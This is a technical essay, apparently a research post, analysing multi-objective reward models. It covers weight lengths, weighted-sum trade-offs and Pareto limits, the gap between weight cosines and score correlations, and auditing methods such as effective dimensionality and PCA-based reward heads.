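The length of a weight vector acts like an extra coefficient. If two objectives have orthogonal weight vectors of lengths 5 and 1, their unweighted mean has a cosine of 0.98 with the long vector and 0.20 with the short one. With 19 orthogonal vectors, one of length 5 and 18 of length 1, the mean has a cosine of 0.76 with the long vector and 0.15 with each of the others.

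The length of a reward direction often has nothing to do with how important its objective is. Fitting a head to ratings from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1 makes its weights four times as large. Wang and colleagues removed this difference from ArmoRM by rescaling the ratings, but other differences can remain. For example, if hidden states vary only slightly in the direction that predicts a quality, the head needs large weights to reproduce the spread of the ratings.

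Before averaging, it may be better to divide each score by its standard deviation over a representative set of responses than to divide each vector by its length, because a long vector doesn't always produce widely varying scores. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to convert symbolic music into programs, describes the same problem for rewards in general. If training adds up the rewards before normalizing them, those with high variance can dominate the total even when the others have substantial coefficients.

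### Changes that leave the total the same

Suppose the developer has dealt with duplicates and unequal lengths, and has chosen every coefficient with care. Some changes in the objectives will still have no effect on the combined score. If Δr is the list of differences between two responses' scores, their combined scores differ by

c·Δr = c_1 Δr_1 + … + c_k Δr_k.

The combined reward doesn't change when the weighted gains and losses balance. With equal coefficients, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a one-point loss in safety. For example, if the helpfulness vector is (2, 1) and the safety vector is (−1, 2), their sum is (1, 3). Moving the hidden state by (3, −1) raises helpfulness by 5 and lowers safety by 5, so the total stays the same.

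With k objectives, the score changes that leave the total the same form a subspace of k − 1 dimensions, so Nvidia's five scores can change in four independent ways without affecting the total. With the 340B model's coefficients, a response that loses a point of correctness can keep its combined score by gaining 0.74 / 0.46 ≈ 1.6 points of coherence. ArmoRM's subspace has 18 dimensions and changes from prompt to prompt because the coefficients do.

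*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) proves that this ambiguity carries over to training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one, usually by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is a weighted sum, two responses in the same group with equal sums get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ.

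In their image captioning application, Ye and colleagues give a weight of 0.1 to a reward for precision, the share of a caption's claims that are correct, and 0.3 to a reward for recall, the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covers. If the share of correct claims falls from 9 in 10 to 6 in 10, a plain sum with those weights falls by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the reference contains ten facts, covering one more of them adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which offsets the entire loss.

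*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them. In its example with three responses, one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). The totals are (1, 1, 1), so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero and learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues argue that separate normalization would produce nonzero advantages. Each reward alone does give nonzero advantages, (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), but with equal weights these add up to zero again.

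Separate normalization changes which trade-offs are hidden, but it can't reveal all of them, because any method that reduces several scores to one number will give some different combinations of scores the same result. It may still improve training for other reasons.

### Options that no weights can select

A further problem can't be fixed by choosing better coefficients. Suppose a system must choose one of three responses. A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, B scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and C scores 0.45 on both.

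| Response | Scores | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.7, 0.3 | Weights 0.3, 0.7 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, C always scores 0.45. At least one of the two weights must be 0.5 or more, so A or B always scores at least 0.5, and C never wins. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Negative weights could select C, but they would also rank a response that scored zero on both objectives above C.

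C is still a reasonable choice. It is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B, so no weighted sum of the scores ranks it first. If C scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would lie above the line and would win whenever the weight on helpfulness was between 0.45 and 0.55.

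The limitation is well known in engineering, and Das and Dennis (1997) examined it in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. It applies directly to best-of-n sampling because the list of candidates is finite. A gating network doesn't help, because all responses to a prompt share the same coefficients.

The limitation is less clear-cut in training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights miss some of the best trade-offs a language model could reach. But *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system allowed to act at random can make up for such missed trade-offs by choosing randomly among other options. A language model that gave response A half the time and B the other half would average 0.5 on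 both objectives, better than C. If a weighted sum still misses a trade-off in average scores, the cause must be a limit on what the network can represent or what training can reach.

Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on whether people care about the average outcome or each individual one. Hayes and colleagues give the example of patients, who would probably object to having their medicine chosen at random. Similarly, giving one user a safe but useless answer doesn't help another user who gets an unsafe one.

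Nonlinear rules can select C without mixing. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use the family

R = (c_1 r_1^p + … + c_k r_k^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. As p falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. With equal weights and p = 0.5, A and B each score 0.25, while C still scores 0.45 and wins. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes another rule, which measures how far each objective falls short of its best attainable value and tries to make the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. The best value here is 1 on both objectives, so with equal weights C has the smallest maximum shortfall, 0.55 compared with 1 for A and B.

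These rules need scores with a meaningful zero and comparable scales. Adding 10 to every safety score doesn't change the ranking by weighted sum, but it can change which objective is lowest. Bradley-Terry scores are therefore a poor fit, because their zero point is arbitrary. A nonlinear rule also has no single aggregate direction, so an analysis built around one vector would not apply.

Strict priorities are also difficult to express as a sum. Suppose safety should always come first, with helpfulness used only to break ties. If ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 4, coefficients of 5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness are enough, because one point of safety outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness. If scores are continuous, no finite coefficient works for every possible gap. With the same coefficients, a safety lead of 0.01 would contribute only 0.05, and a helpfulness lead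 of 0.1 would overturn it. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use such strict orderings as part of their case against reducing every goal to a single reward. Replying to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, they accept that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but object that linear weighting restricts which solutions a system can find.

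### Choosing with a sum and explaining with one

A weighted sum can still be a good way to choose between responses. A reward model has to rank them, and as Hayes and colleagues point out, any function that turns several scores into one number puts all the options in order. If a developer has decided that a point of helpfulness is worth a point of safety, a sum with equal coefficients applies that decision exactly, and two responses that differ only by that exchange should tie. A weighted sum also suits objectives that are goods with market prices, since the total value of the goods is the sum of each one's price times its quantity.

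This defense depends on someone having deliberately chosen the coefficients. It is weaker when a developer found them by searching for the best benchmark score, or left them equal by default. How the sum weighs safety against helpfulness is then partly an accident of the benchmark or of how many datasets measured each quality.

The lost information matters most when someone uses the total to explain a choice or to audit a reward model. Hayes and colleagues describe a robot that collides with a vase and destroys it. With a single reward, the robot might explain that it didn't swerve because swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner could then question the estimate of the risk to the dog, or accept the estimate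 and object to the trade-off. A bad estimate and a bad trade-off need different fixes, and the 3.451 difference doesn't show which one is at fault.

A developer can rank responses by the sum and still keep the information needed for an audit. Models like ArmoRM compute the separate scores anyway, so recording c_j Δr_j for every objective when comparing two responses takes almost no extra computation. These contributions add up exactly to the difference in the combined score. If the total is 0, the record shows whether the responses were equal on every objective or whether a 5-point gain in helpfulness offset a 5-point loss in safety.

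## Does a cosine near zero mean that two objectives are independent?

Two objectives with a cosine near zero are not necessarily independent. Their weight vectors can be orthogonal while their scores nearly always rise and fall together. The score correlation, unlike the weight cosine, depends on how hidden states vary across responses. If hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, two heads that both put a little weight on those directions will give correlated scores, even if the rest of their weights are very different.

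### From weights to score correlation

Let μ be the average hidden state over a set of responses. Subtracting the average score from r_i removes the constant b_i and leaves w_i·(h − μ). The covariance of two scores then works out to

w_iᵀ Σ w_j,

where Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. This matrix is the activation covariance. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate of the hidden state, and the other entries hold the covariances between coordinates. Setting j = i gives the variance of a score, so the score correlation is

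corr(r_i, r_j) = w_iᵀΣw_j / √(w_iᵀΣw_i · w_jᵀΣw_j).

The weight cosine has the same formula as the score correlation, but without Σ. We can check the correlation formula on the four responses in the first section, whose hidden states have a Σ with 6.5 in both diagonal entries and −2.5 elsewhere. For the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), the covariance is 13.5 and both variances are 22.5, so the correlation is 0.6, as before.

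If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, every direction has the same variance, which cancels, so the correlation equals the cosine. For any other Σ, the two differ for some pair of vectors. Any such Σ has two perpendicular unit vectors u and v whose scores are uncorrelated and have different variances, s² and t². The vectors u + v and u − v are also perpendicular, so their cosine is zero, but their scores have a nonzero correlation of (s² − t²) / (s² + t²).

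In example A, the weight vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. The two coordinates of the hidden state are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1. The covariance of the scores is 9 − 1 = 8 and each score has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so the correlation is 0.8.

In example B, the weight vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.5 / √(2 × 1.25) = 0.32. This time the coordinates have variances of 1 and 9. The covariance of the scores is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 and their variances are 10 and 3.25, so their correlation is −0.61, opposite in sign to the cosine.

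Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The blog post *do reward models encode what their labels claim*, which audits ArmoRM, reduced the model's 4,096-dimensional hidden states to the 50 directions with the most variance, and these retained 79.8% of the total. If the variance were evenly spread, any 50 directions would hold about 1%.

Because so much of the variance lies in so few directions, a tiny overlap in weights can produce a large correlation between scores. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 64, the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, and all are uncorrelated. Two weight vectors of length 1 each put a weight of 1/64 on the large coordinate, and their remaining weights are orthogonal. The cosine of the two vectors is 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. The large coordinate contributes 64² × (1/64)² = 1 to the covariance of the two scores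 and to the variance of each. The other coordinates add nothing to the covariance and about 1 to each variance, so the correlation is about 0.5.

*ODIN* (2024), a method for keeping response length out of the reward, trains one head for quality and another for length, with a separate loss for each of the two measures. One loss pushes the heads' weight vectors toward orthogonality, and the other pushes the correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens toward zero. ODIN also trains the network beneath the heads, so both losses can change the hidden states and therefore Σ. ArmoRM's network is frozen, so changing its heads' weights can't change Σ.

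Even a score correlation of zero wouldn't establish independence, because correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose three responses score −1, 0 and 1 for verbosity and 0, 1 and 0 for helpfulness. The correlation is zero, but the verbosity score determines the helpfulness score, which is 1 at medium verbosity and 0 at either extreme.

### What counts as a small cosine in 4,096 dimensions

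Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second vector of length 1 is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of all 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. ArmoRM's 19 heads form 171 pairs, and if their directions were random, the largest cosine among them would typically be about 0.045 in absolute value.

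We should therefore expect a cosine near zero by default, so it is weak evidence that training separated two qualities. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how this affected research on concepts in language models. Park and colleagues had reported that concepts that can vary separately have orthogonal vectors under a measure adjusted for covariance. Golechha and Nandi later weakened this claim by observing that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in such large spaces.

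A cosine of 0.15 is nearly ten standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to arise by chance if the directions could have pointed anywhere. But if training confines the weight vectors to a smaller subspace of, say, 100 dimensions, the standard deviation for random vectors is 0.1, and a cosine of 0.15 would be unremarkable.

Nadaf's reward-lens library labels a pair of objectives aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is within 0.2 of zero, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. It classifies any other cosine by its sign. A pair with a cosine of 0.15 is therefore labelled orthogonal, which is a reasonable rough description of the angle, about 81 degrees. But the label would mislead a user who takes "orthogonal" to mean "unrelated", because random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine that large.

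The cut-offs also fail on both worked examples. The library would label the weight vectors in example A orthogonal, even though their scores have a correlation of 0.8. In example B, the cosine of 0.32 falls between the orthogonal and aligned bands, so the library goes by the cosine's sign, which is positive, even though the scores have a correlation of −0.61. The labels are supposed to indicate whether it is safe to optimize two rewards together, so a developer who relied on them would miss the conflict in example B.

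Moving the cut-offs wouldn't help, because two objectives with a cosine of zero can have almost any score correlation. A better check is to score a set of responses on both objectives and correlate the scores. This gives the same number as the formula with Σ, but doesn't require estimating a matrix with more than 8 million distinct entries.

### Different weights, same scores

Another weakness of the weight cosine is that different weights can produce the same scores. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates and the third is always zero. The weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. We could replace them with (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8, or with (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −2), whose cosine is −0.8, without changing any score.

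More generally, if hidden states never vary along some direction, adding a component along it to w_i changes the score by at most a constant, which b_i can offset. The data therefore can't determine that component. In the example, the third weight's gradient is always zero, so gradient descent would leave the weight at its random starting value unless the training also penalized large weights.

Zhang and colleagues rule this case out in their theorem by assuming that the matrices they compute from hidden states are positive-definite, so no direction has a value of zero. But directions with very little variance cause a milder version of the problem. The data contain little information about the weights along these directions, so a regression's estimates of them are noisy. Suppose two heads should have the same weight vector, of length 1, but each also has independent noise of length 3 along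 these directions. The two noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors usually are, so the cosine between the heads is only about 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Their scores still agree almost perfectly, because the noise multiplies coordinates that hardly change. Such noise could partly explain low cosines between heads fitted to different datasets.

The scale of the coordinates is also arbitrary. In a reward model built on Llama, the final normalization step multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, called the gain, just before the head. Dividing a gain by 3 and tripling the matching weights in the head changes no score. Doing this to the first coordinate in example A changes the weight vectors to (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Doing it to the second coordinate instead gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine is −0.8. Nadaf reads the weight vector from the head alone, so the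 library's cosines depend on how the model splits the scale between the gains and the head.

The covariance-weighted similarity is 0.8 in all three versions because Σ changes along with the weights. The plain cosine is 0.8 only in the version where both coordinates have a variance of 1.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyzes the same ambiguity in recommender systems. The models it studies predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector, much as a reward model takes the dot product of a hidden state and a weight vector. Under one common training objective, stretching a coordinate in every item vector and shrinking it in every user vector changes neither the predictions nor the loss. In one special case, an equally valid choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different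 items exactly zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, different scalings gave very different patterns of cosines for the same predictions.

The result depends on how training penalizes large weights. A second common objective penalizes the user vectors and the item vectors separately, which leaves only one scaling. Steck and colleagues point out that the resulting cosines, though unique, aren't necessarily the best measure of similarity. They expect cosines in deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers often have different penalties.

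*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective. Bouhsine argues that cosines are meaningful if training keeps every vector at length 1, because rescaling the coordinates would then break that constraint. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions.

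Bouhsine's proof doesn't carry over to a reward model, which has few weight vectors and many dimensions. Scaled to length 1, the vectors in example A are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). Both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.8. Dividing the hidden states' coordinates by the same numbers would keep every score the same. ArmoRM has 19 weight vectors, so fixing their lengths gives only 19 constraints, which can't determine 4,096 scaling factors.

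*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that ordinary angles between directions depend on the chosen parameterization. The weight cosine is still useful for describing the effect of editing activations in one particular set of coordinates. If a researcher adds a multiple of w_j to the hidden state, r_i changes in proportion to w_i·w_j, whatever Σ is.

### Why concept directions can align when weights don't

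Nadaf's conflict analysis accepts either the rows of the head or concept directions learned from pairs of texts. The library applies the same cut-offs to both, although rows and concept directions are different kinds of object.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this difference between the weights that extract a signal and the pattern that the signal leaves in the data. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a large weight although it records none of the brain signal. The pattern is (1, 0), because a change in the brain signal affects only the first sensor.

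A reward head can work in the same way. If one coordinate of the hidden state reflects both helpfulness and length, and another reflects only length, a helpfulness head may put a large negative weight on the second coordinate to cancel out length.

Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single score, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the covariance of each coordinate with the score. Suppose someone fits a linear head by least squares to labels y, where y is 1 for helpful texts and 0 for unhelpful ones. The fitted weights satisfy Σw = Cov(h, y). That covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, where p is the share of helpful texts. The concept direction is this difference, so it is exactly proportional to Σw, and therefore to the pattern. The match is only approximate when the concept direction comes from different texts than the head, as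 it normally would for ArmoRM.

Multiplying by Σ stretches a vector along the directions in which hidden states vary most, which can reduce the angle between two orthogonal weight vectors. The concept directions are (9, 1) and (9, −1) in example A, and (1, 9) and (1, −4.5) in example B.

| | Weight cosine | Score correlation | Cosine between concept directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
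| Example B | 0.32 | −0.61 | −0.95 |

With concept directions, the library would label example A aligned and example B in conflict. Both labels agree with the scores, but the cosines overstate the relationship because Σ appears twice in their dot product (w_iᵀΣ²w_j) and only once in the score covariance. A few high-variance directions can dominate the cosine, so concept directions for quite different qualities may look alike.

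The result also depends on the choice of texts. If helpful texts also tend to be long, the concept direction for helpfulness includes length. Haufe and colleagues give a formula that separates the effects of several scores, A = ΣWΣ_s⁻¹, where the columns of W are the weight vectors and Σ_s is the covariance matrix of the scores. In example A, it gives the patterns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are orthogonal. A step of (0.5, 0.5) raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Text pairs that differed in helpfulness but matched in verbosity would approximate this kind of direction, while pairs in which verbosity varied freely would give a direction closer to (9, 1).

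*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction that reads it out. This can't happen if both vectors have lengths near 1, but standard reward heads don't have that constraint. So a reward model can have aligned concept directions and nearly orthogonal weights, and researchers have reported both for ArmoRM.

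### Which responses should Σ describe?

The covariance-weighted similarity no longer depends on arbitrary coordinates, but it does depend on the data. Σ changes with the set of responses, so the same two heads can be positively correlated on one set and negatively correlated on another.

Differences between prompts are one reason. The covariance over a whole dataset is the average covariance among responses to the same prompt plus the covariance of the prompts' average hidden states. In example A, the two coordinates had variances of 9 and 1. Suppose differences between prompts account for 8.8 and 0.2 of these, which leaves 0.2 and 0.8 within each prompt. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.8 across all responses, but among responses to the same prompt their correlation is (0.2 − 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.8) = −0.6.

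This could easily happen with helpfulness and verbosity. Some questions may draw long, useful answers and others short, useless ones, which produces a positive correlation across the dataset. For any one question, the longer answers may still be less helpful. Best-of-n sampling only compares responses to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the average reward of each prompt's responses, so the within-prompt correlation matters for both. The correlation across prompts better describes how the scores vary over a whole dataset.

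The theorem by Zhang and colleagues uses one matrix for the differences between chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt, and another for individual responses across prompts. Both are computed without subtracting the mean, so neither can simply replace Σ in the correlation formula.

Training a language model changes Σ again, because the model starts to write different responses. ODIN's paper notes that the covariance between reward and length can be "constantly changing during RL", which makes it hard to remove length with a penalty worked out in advance. In example A, the sum of the two scores is (h_1 + h_2) + (h_1 − h_2) = 2h_1, so training on the sum rewards only the first coordinate. If the model learned to give every response the same high value of h_1, only h_2 would still vary. Any increase in h_2 raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the correlation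 would go from 0.8 to −1 without any change to the reward model. A developer would have to keep scoring new responses during training to notice such a shift.

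## How can objective directions be compared?

Comparing two objectives takes more than one number, because the cosine between their weight vectors doesn't depend on the responses, while the correlation between their scores does. An auditor can start with comparisons that need only the weights, then score some responses, and finish with experiments that change a text or a hidden state.

### Cosines between the heads

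The cheapest comparison is the matrix of weight cosines, whose entry for objectives i and j is

K_ij = w_i·w_j / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖).

The cosine matrix shows which other scores rise and which fall when the final hidden state moves along one head's direction. It also reveals exact duplicates, because two heads with a cosine of 1 always rank responses the same way. Multiplying all of a head's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the matrix, and neither does rotating the whole hidden space.

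Rescaling individual coordinates changes the cosine, as the three versions of example A showed. Multiplying each weight by its coordinate's normalization gain before computing the cosines solves part of the problem, because all three versions then have the same cosine. But that cosine is 0, while the correlation between the scores is 0.8.

An auditor should also find out how high a cosine could be. If two helpfulness heads, each fitted to half of the rating data, have a cosine of only 0.4, then a cosine of 0.35 between helpfulness and correctness is close to the highest value anyone could expect. A chance level also helps in interpreting a comparison. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most in a reward model trained for helpfulness with those in one trained for harmlessness. The two sets overlap by about 50%, compared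 with a chance baseline of 30%.

### Correlations between score differences

The next step is to score pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let d be the difference between the two hidden states, taken in random order, and let M be the average of ddᵀ over all pairs. The correlation between two objectives' score differences follows the earlier formula, with M in place of Σ:

ρ_ij = w_iᵀMw_j / √(w_iᵀMw_i · w_jᵀMw_j).

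It shows whether a response that beats another on one objective also tends to beat it on the other. An auditor can compute it from the score differences, without M.

The random order changes the correlation. Suppose chosen responses score 1 point higher than rejected ones on both helpfulness and correctness, on average, and the deviations from those averages are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. If the auditor always subtracts the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's, the ordinary correlation is 0 because it ignores the average gap. With random order, it is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 because one response often scores higher on both objectives. The random-order version of M is the matrix that Zhang and colleagues compute from chosen and rejected responses for their theorem.

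These correlations don't depend on how the hidden state's coordinates are scaled, and they don't change if someone adds a constant to every score for a prompt, but they are noisy in small samples. With 400 independent response pairs, the correlation between two unrelated objectives will fall between about −0.1 and 0.1 in 95% of samples. Among ArmoRM's 171 pairs of heads, eight or nine could fall outside that range by chance. If several response pairs share a prompt, the auditor should resample whole prompts to estimate the error.

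Even a precise correlation may arise either because good responses are good in several ways or because the heads don't distinguish those qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines this in language models that grade essays on several traits. The raw correlations between a judge's trait scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but the paper attributes most of this to good writers being good at several things. After adjusting for each essay's overall quality, the average correlation fell to 0.26.

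One problem with the adjustment is that its result depends on which graders the calibration includes. For the same human graders, the adjusted correlation was between 0 and 0.26 when the calibration included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included language models. A reward-model auditor could instead compare the correlation between the heads' scores with the correlation between human ratings of the same responses. If human ratings of helpfulness and complexity correlate at 0.2 and the heads' scores at 0.7, the heads have probably merged the two qualities. Some of the gap could still come from noise in the human ratings, which lowers their correlation.

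### The effective number of objectives

A matrix for 19 objectives is hard to take in at once. Its eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_k, give a rough idea of how many separate things the scores measure. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one weighted combination of the scores, after rescaling every score to a variance of 1. The effective number of objectives is

N_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If all k scores are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is k, the rest are zero, and N_eff is 1. If the scores are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and N_eff is k. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) describes such measures as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance.

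Neuroscientists call this formula the participation ratio, and *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* rewrites it without eigenvalues. For a correlation matrix, it becomes k² divided by the sum of all the squared entries. Suppose helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.6, and safety has a correlation of −0.7 with each of them. The squared entries add up to

3 + 2 × (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.49) = 5.68,

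so the effective number is 9 / 5.68, or about 1.6. The eigenvalues are 2.33, 0.40 and 0.27, and the combination with the largest eigenvalue accounts for 78% of the total variance.

The effective number depends on squared correlations, so it doesn't distinguish agreement from conflict. If safety had a correlation of +0.7 with the other two objectives instead of −0.7, N_eff would still be 1.6. But if each score is rescaled to a variance of 1, the variance of their sum would rise from 1.4 to 7. In the original example, safety's covariance with this sum is 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is a correlation of −0.34. Responses with higher totals therefore tend to score lower on safety, even though safety has the same positive coefficient as the others. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue shows the conflict by giving helpfulness and correctness one sign and safety the other, so an auditor should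 report these signs along with N_eff.

Noise raises the effective number, N_eff. Two scores that would be perfectly correlated without noise have an N_eff of 1, but if noise lowers their correlation to 0.5, N_eff rises to 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. Small samples lower N_eff, because chance correlations make unrelated scores look related. With 50 pairs of responses, 19 uncorrelated objectives would have an N_eff of about 14 instead of 19. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that all existing measures of this kind depend on sample size.

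The result also depends on the formula. Another measure Del Giudice discusses, based on the entropy of the eigenvalues, gives 2.0 for the three-objective example. Using covariances instead of correlations would give more influence to scores with a large variance. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a related measure that combines redundancy with how evenly the total weights its rewards. This measure also treats positive and negative correlations alike.

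A low effective number doesn't mean that a developer can safely drop objectives. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the effective rank of the rewards' covariance early in training to help decide how many combined rewards to keep. This makes sense for compression, but a safety score that is nearly constant except on a few dangerous prompts would add almost nothing to the covariance, even though those prompts may be the main reason for having the score.

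### Principal components of preference pairs

The methods so far start from named objectives. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for directions in preference pairs that have no ratings for separate qualities. They subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the orthogonal direction along which they vary most, and so on. Luo and colleagues use each component as a separate reward head and call the result Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs). The sign of a component v is arbitrary, so they consider both v and −v.

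These components are both orthogonal and uncorrelated, a combination that trained heads usually lack. If S is the covariance matrix of the differences, each component satisfies Sv_j = λ_j v_j. The covariance between the scores of two components is then

v_iᵀSv_j = λ_j v_iᵀv_j = 0,

because the components are orthogonal. This would be true even for random text, so it isn't evidence that human preferences divide into independent parts. It also holds only for the data that produced S. If two components have variances of 9 and 1 on the original pairs, and new pairs have the same variances but a covariance of 2, the correlation on the new pairs is 2/3.

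Luo and colleagues try to derive the method from the Bradley-Terry loss, but the derivation doesn't favor directions with high variance. They approximate the gradient for small score differences and get an eigenvector equation with an unspecified constant, c. Working out the approximation gives c = −1/4, so for centered differences and weight vectors of a fixed length, the approximate loss is lowest along the component with the least variance. PCA also makes almost no use of the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of the difference vector z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the labels affect the result only through the average difference that centering subtracts.

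The support for DRMs is therefore experimental. Luo and colleagues ran PCA on hidden states from two existing reward models, using about 550,000 preference pairs, and kept the top 100 components. They tested these on RewardBench and on five categories of Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a test set in which the preferred response depends on a stated criterion such as humor or scientific rigor. For the 2-billion-parameter model, one component reached 96% accuracy on humor, compared with 69% for a single trained head. The best component for user-friendliness reached 80%, compared with 51% for the trained head.

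These scores come from the best of 100 components, chosen on the test data itself, so they overstate what a user could expect. But if all 100 components guessed at random on 85 pairs, the best would typically score about 64%, so selection alone can't explain scores this high.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues combined the components using a few labeled pairs from each category, 5 for RPR and 15 for RewardBench. They made each component's coefficient proportional to exp(−L), where L is the component's loss on those pairs. They did the same with 100 random directions.

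| Overall accuracy | RPR, 2B model | RPR, 8B model | RewardBench, 2B model | RewardBench, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Random heads, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| Random heads, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

The principal components did best in every column. The random heads are a fairer comparison than the single head, which was not adapted to each category. On the smaller model, the better set of random heads achieved about 70% of the gain on both tests. Much of the benefit there came from choosing new coefficients for many directions, not from the particular directions PCA found.

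The method also worked on hidden states from an ordinary chat model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues report gains of 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR over a single trained head, but in their results table those are the gains over random heads. The gains over the trained head in that table are about 9% and 7%.

Luo and colleagues also compare qualities by correlating their lists of 100 coefficients. Storytelling and humor had a correlation of about 0.87, while scientific rigor and chat had one of −0.46. The negative correlation means that components that classify one quality well tend to do worse on the other. It doesn't establish that making a response more rigorous makes it worse as chat, so Luo and colleagues go too far in suggesting that it may indicate a conflict.

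For a model with named heads, PCA is most useful for finding the source of a correlation. The covariance between two heads' scores is the sum of λ_m (w_i·v_m)(w_j·v_m) over all components m. In example A, the components are the two coordinate axes, which contribute 9 and −1 to the covariance of 8. An auditor could read the response pairs that differ most along the first axis. If the paired responses differ mainly in length, length probably explains the correlation.

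### Principal angles between sets of heads

A table of cosines between individual heads can be misleading when the question is whether two sets of heads cover the same qualities. ArmoRM, for example, has five heads from HelpSteer and five from UltraFeedback, which gives 25 cosines between the sets. In a smaller example, let one set be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Both sets span the same plane, so weighted sums of either set can reproduce every score from the other, apart from a constant. Yet every cosine between the sets is 0.71 or −0.71, which suggests only a partial match.

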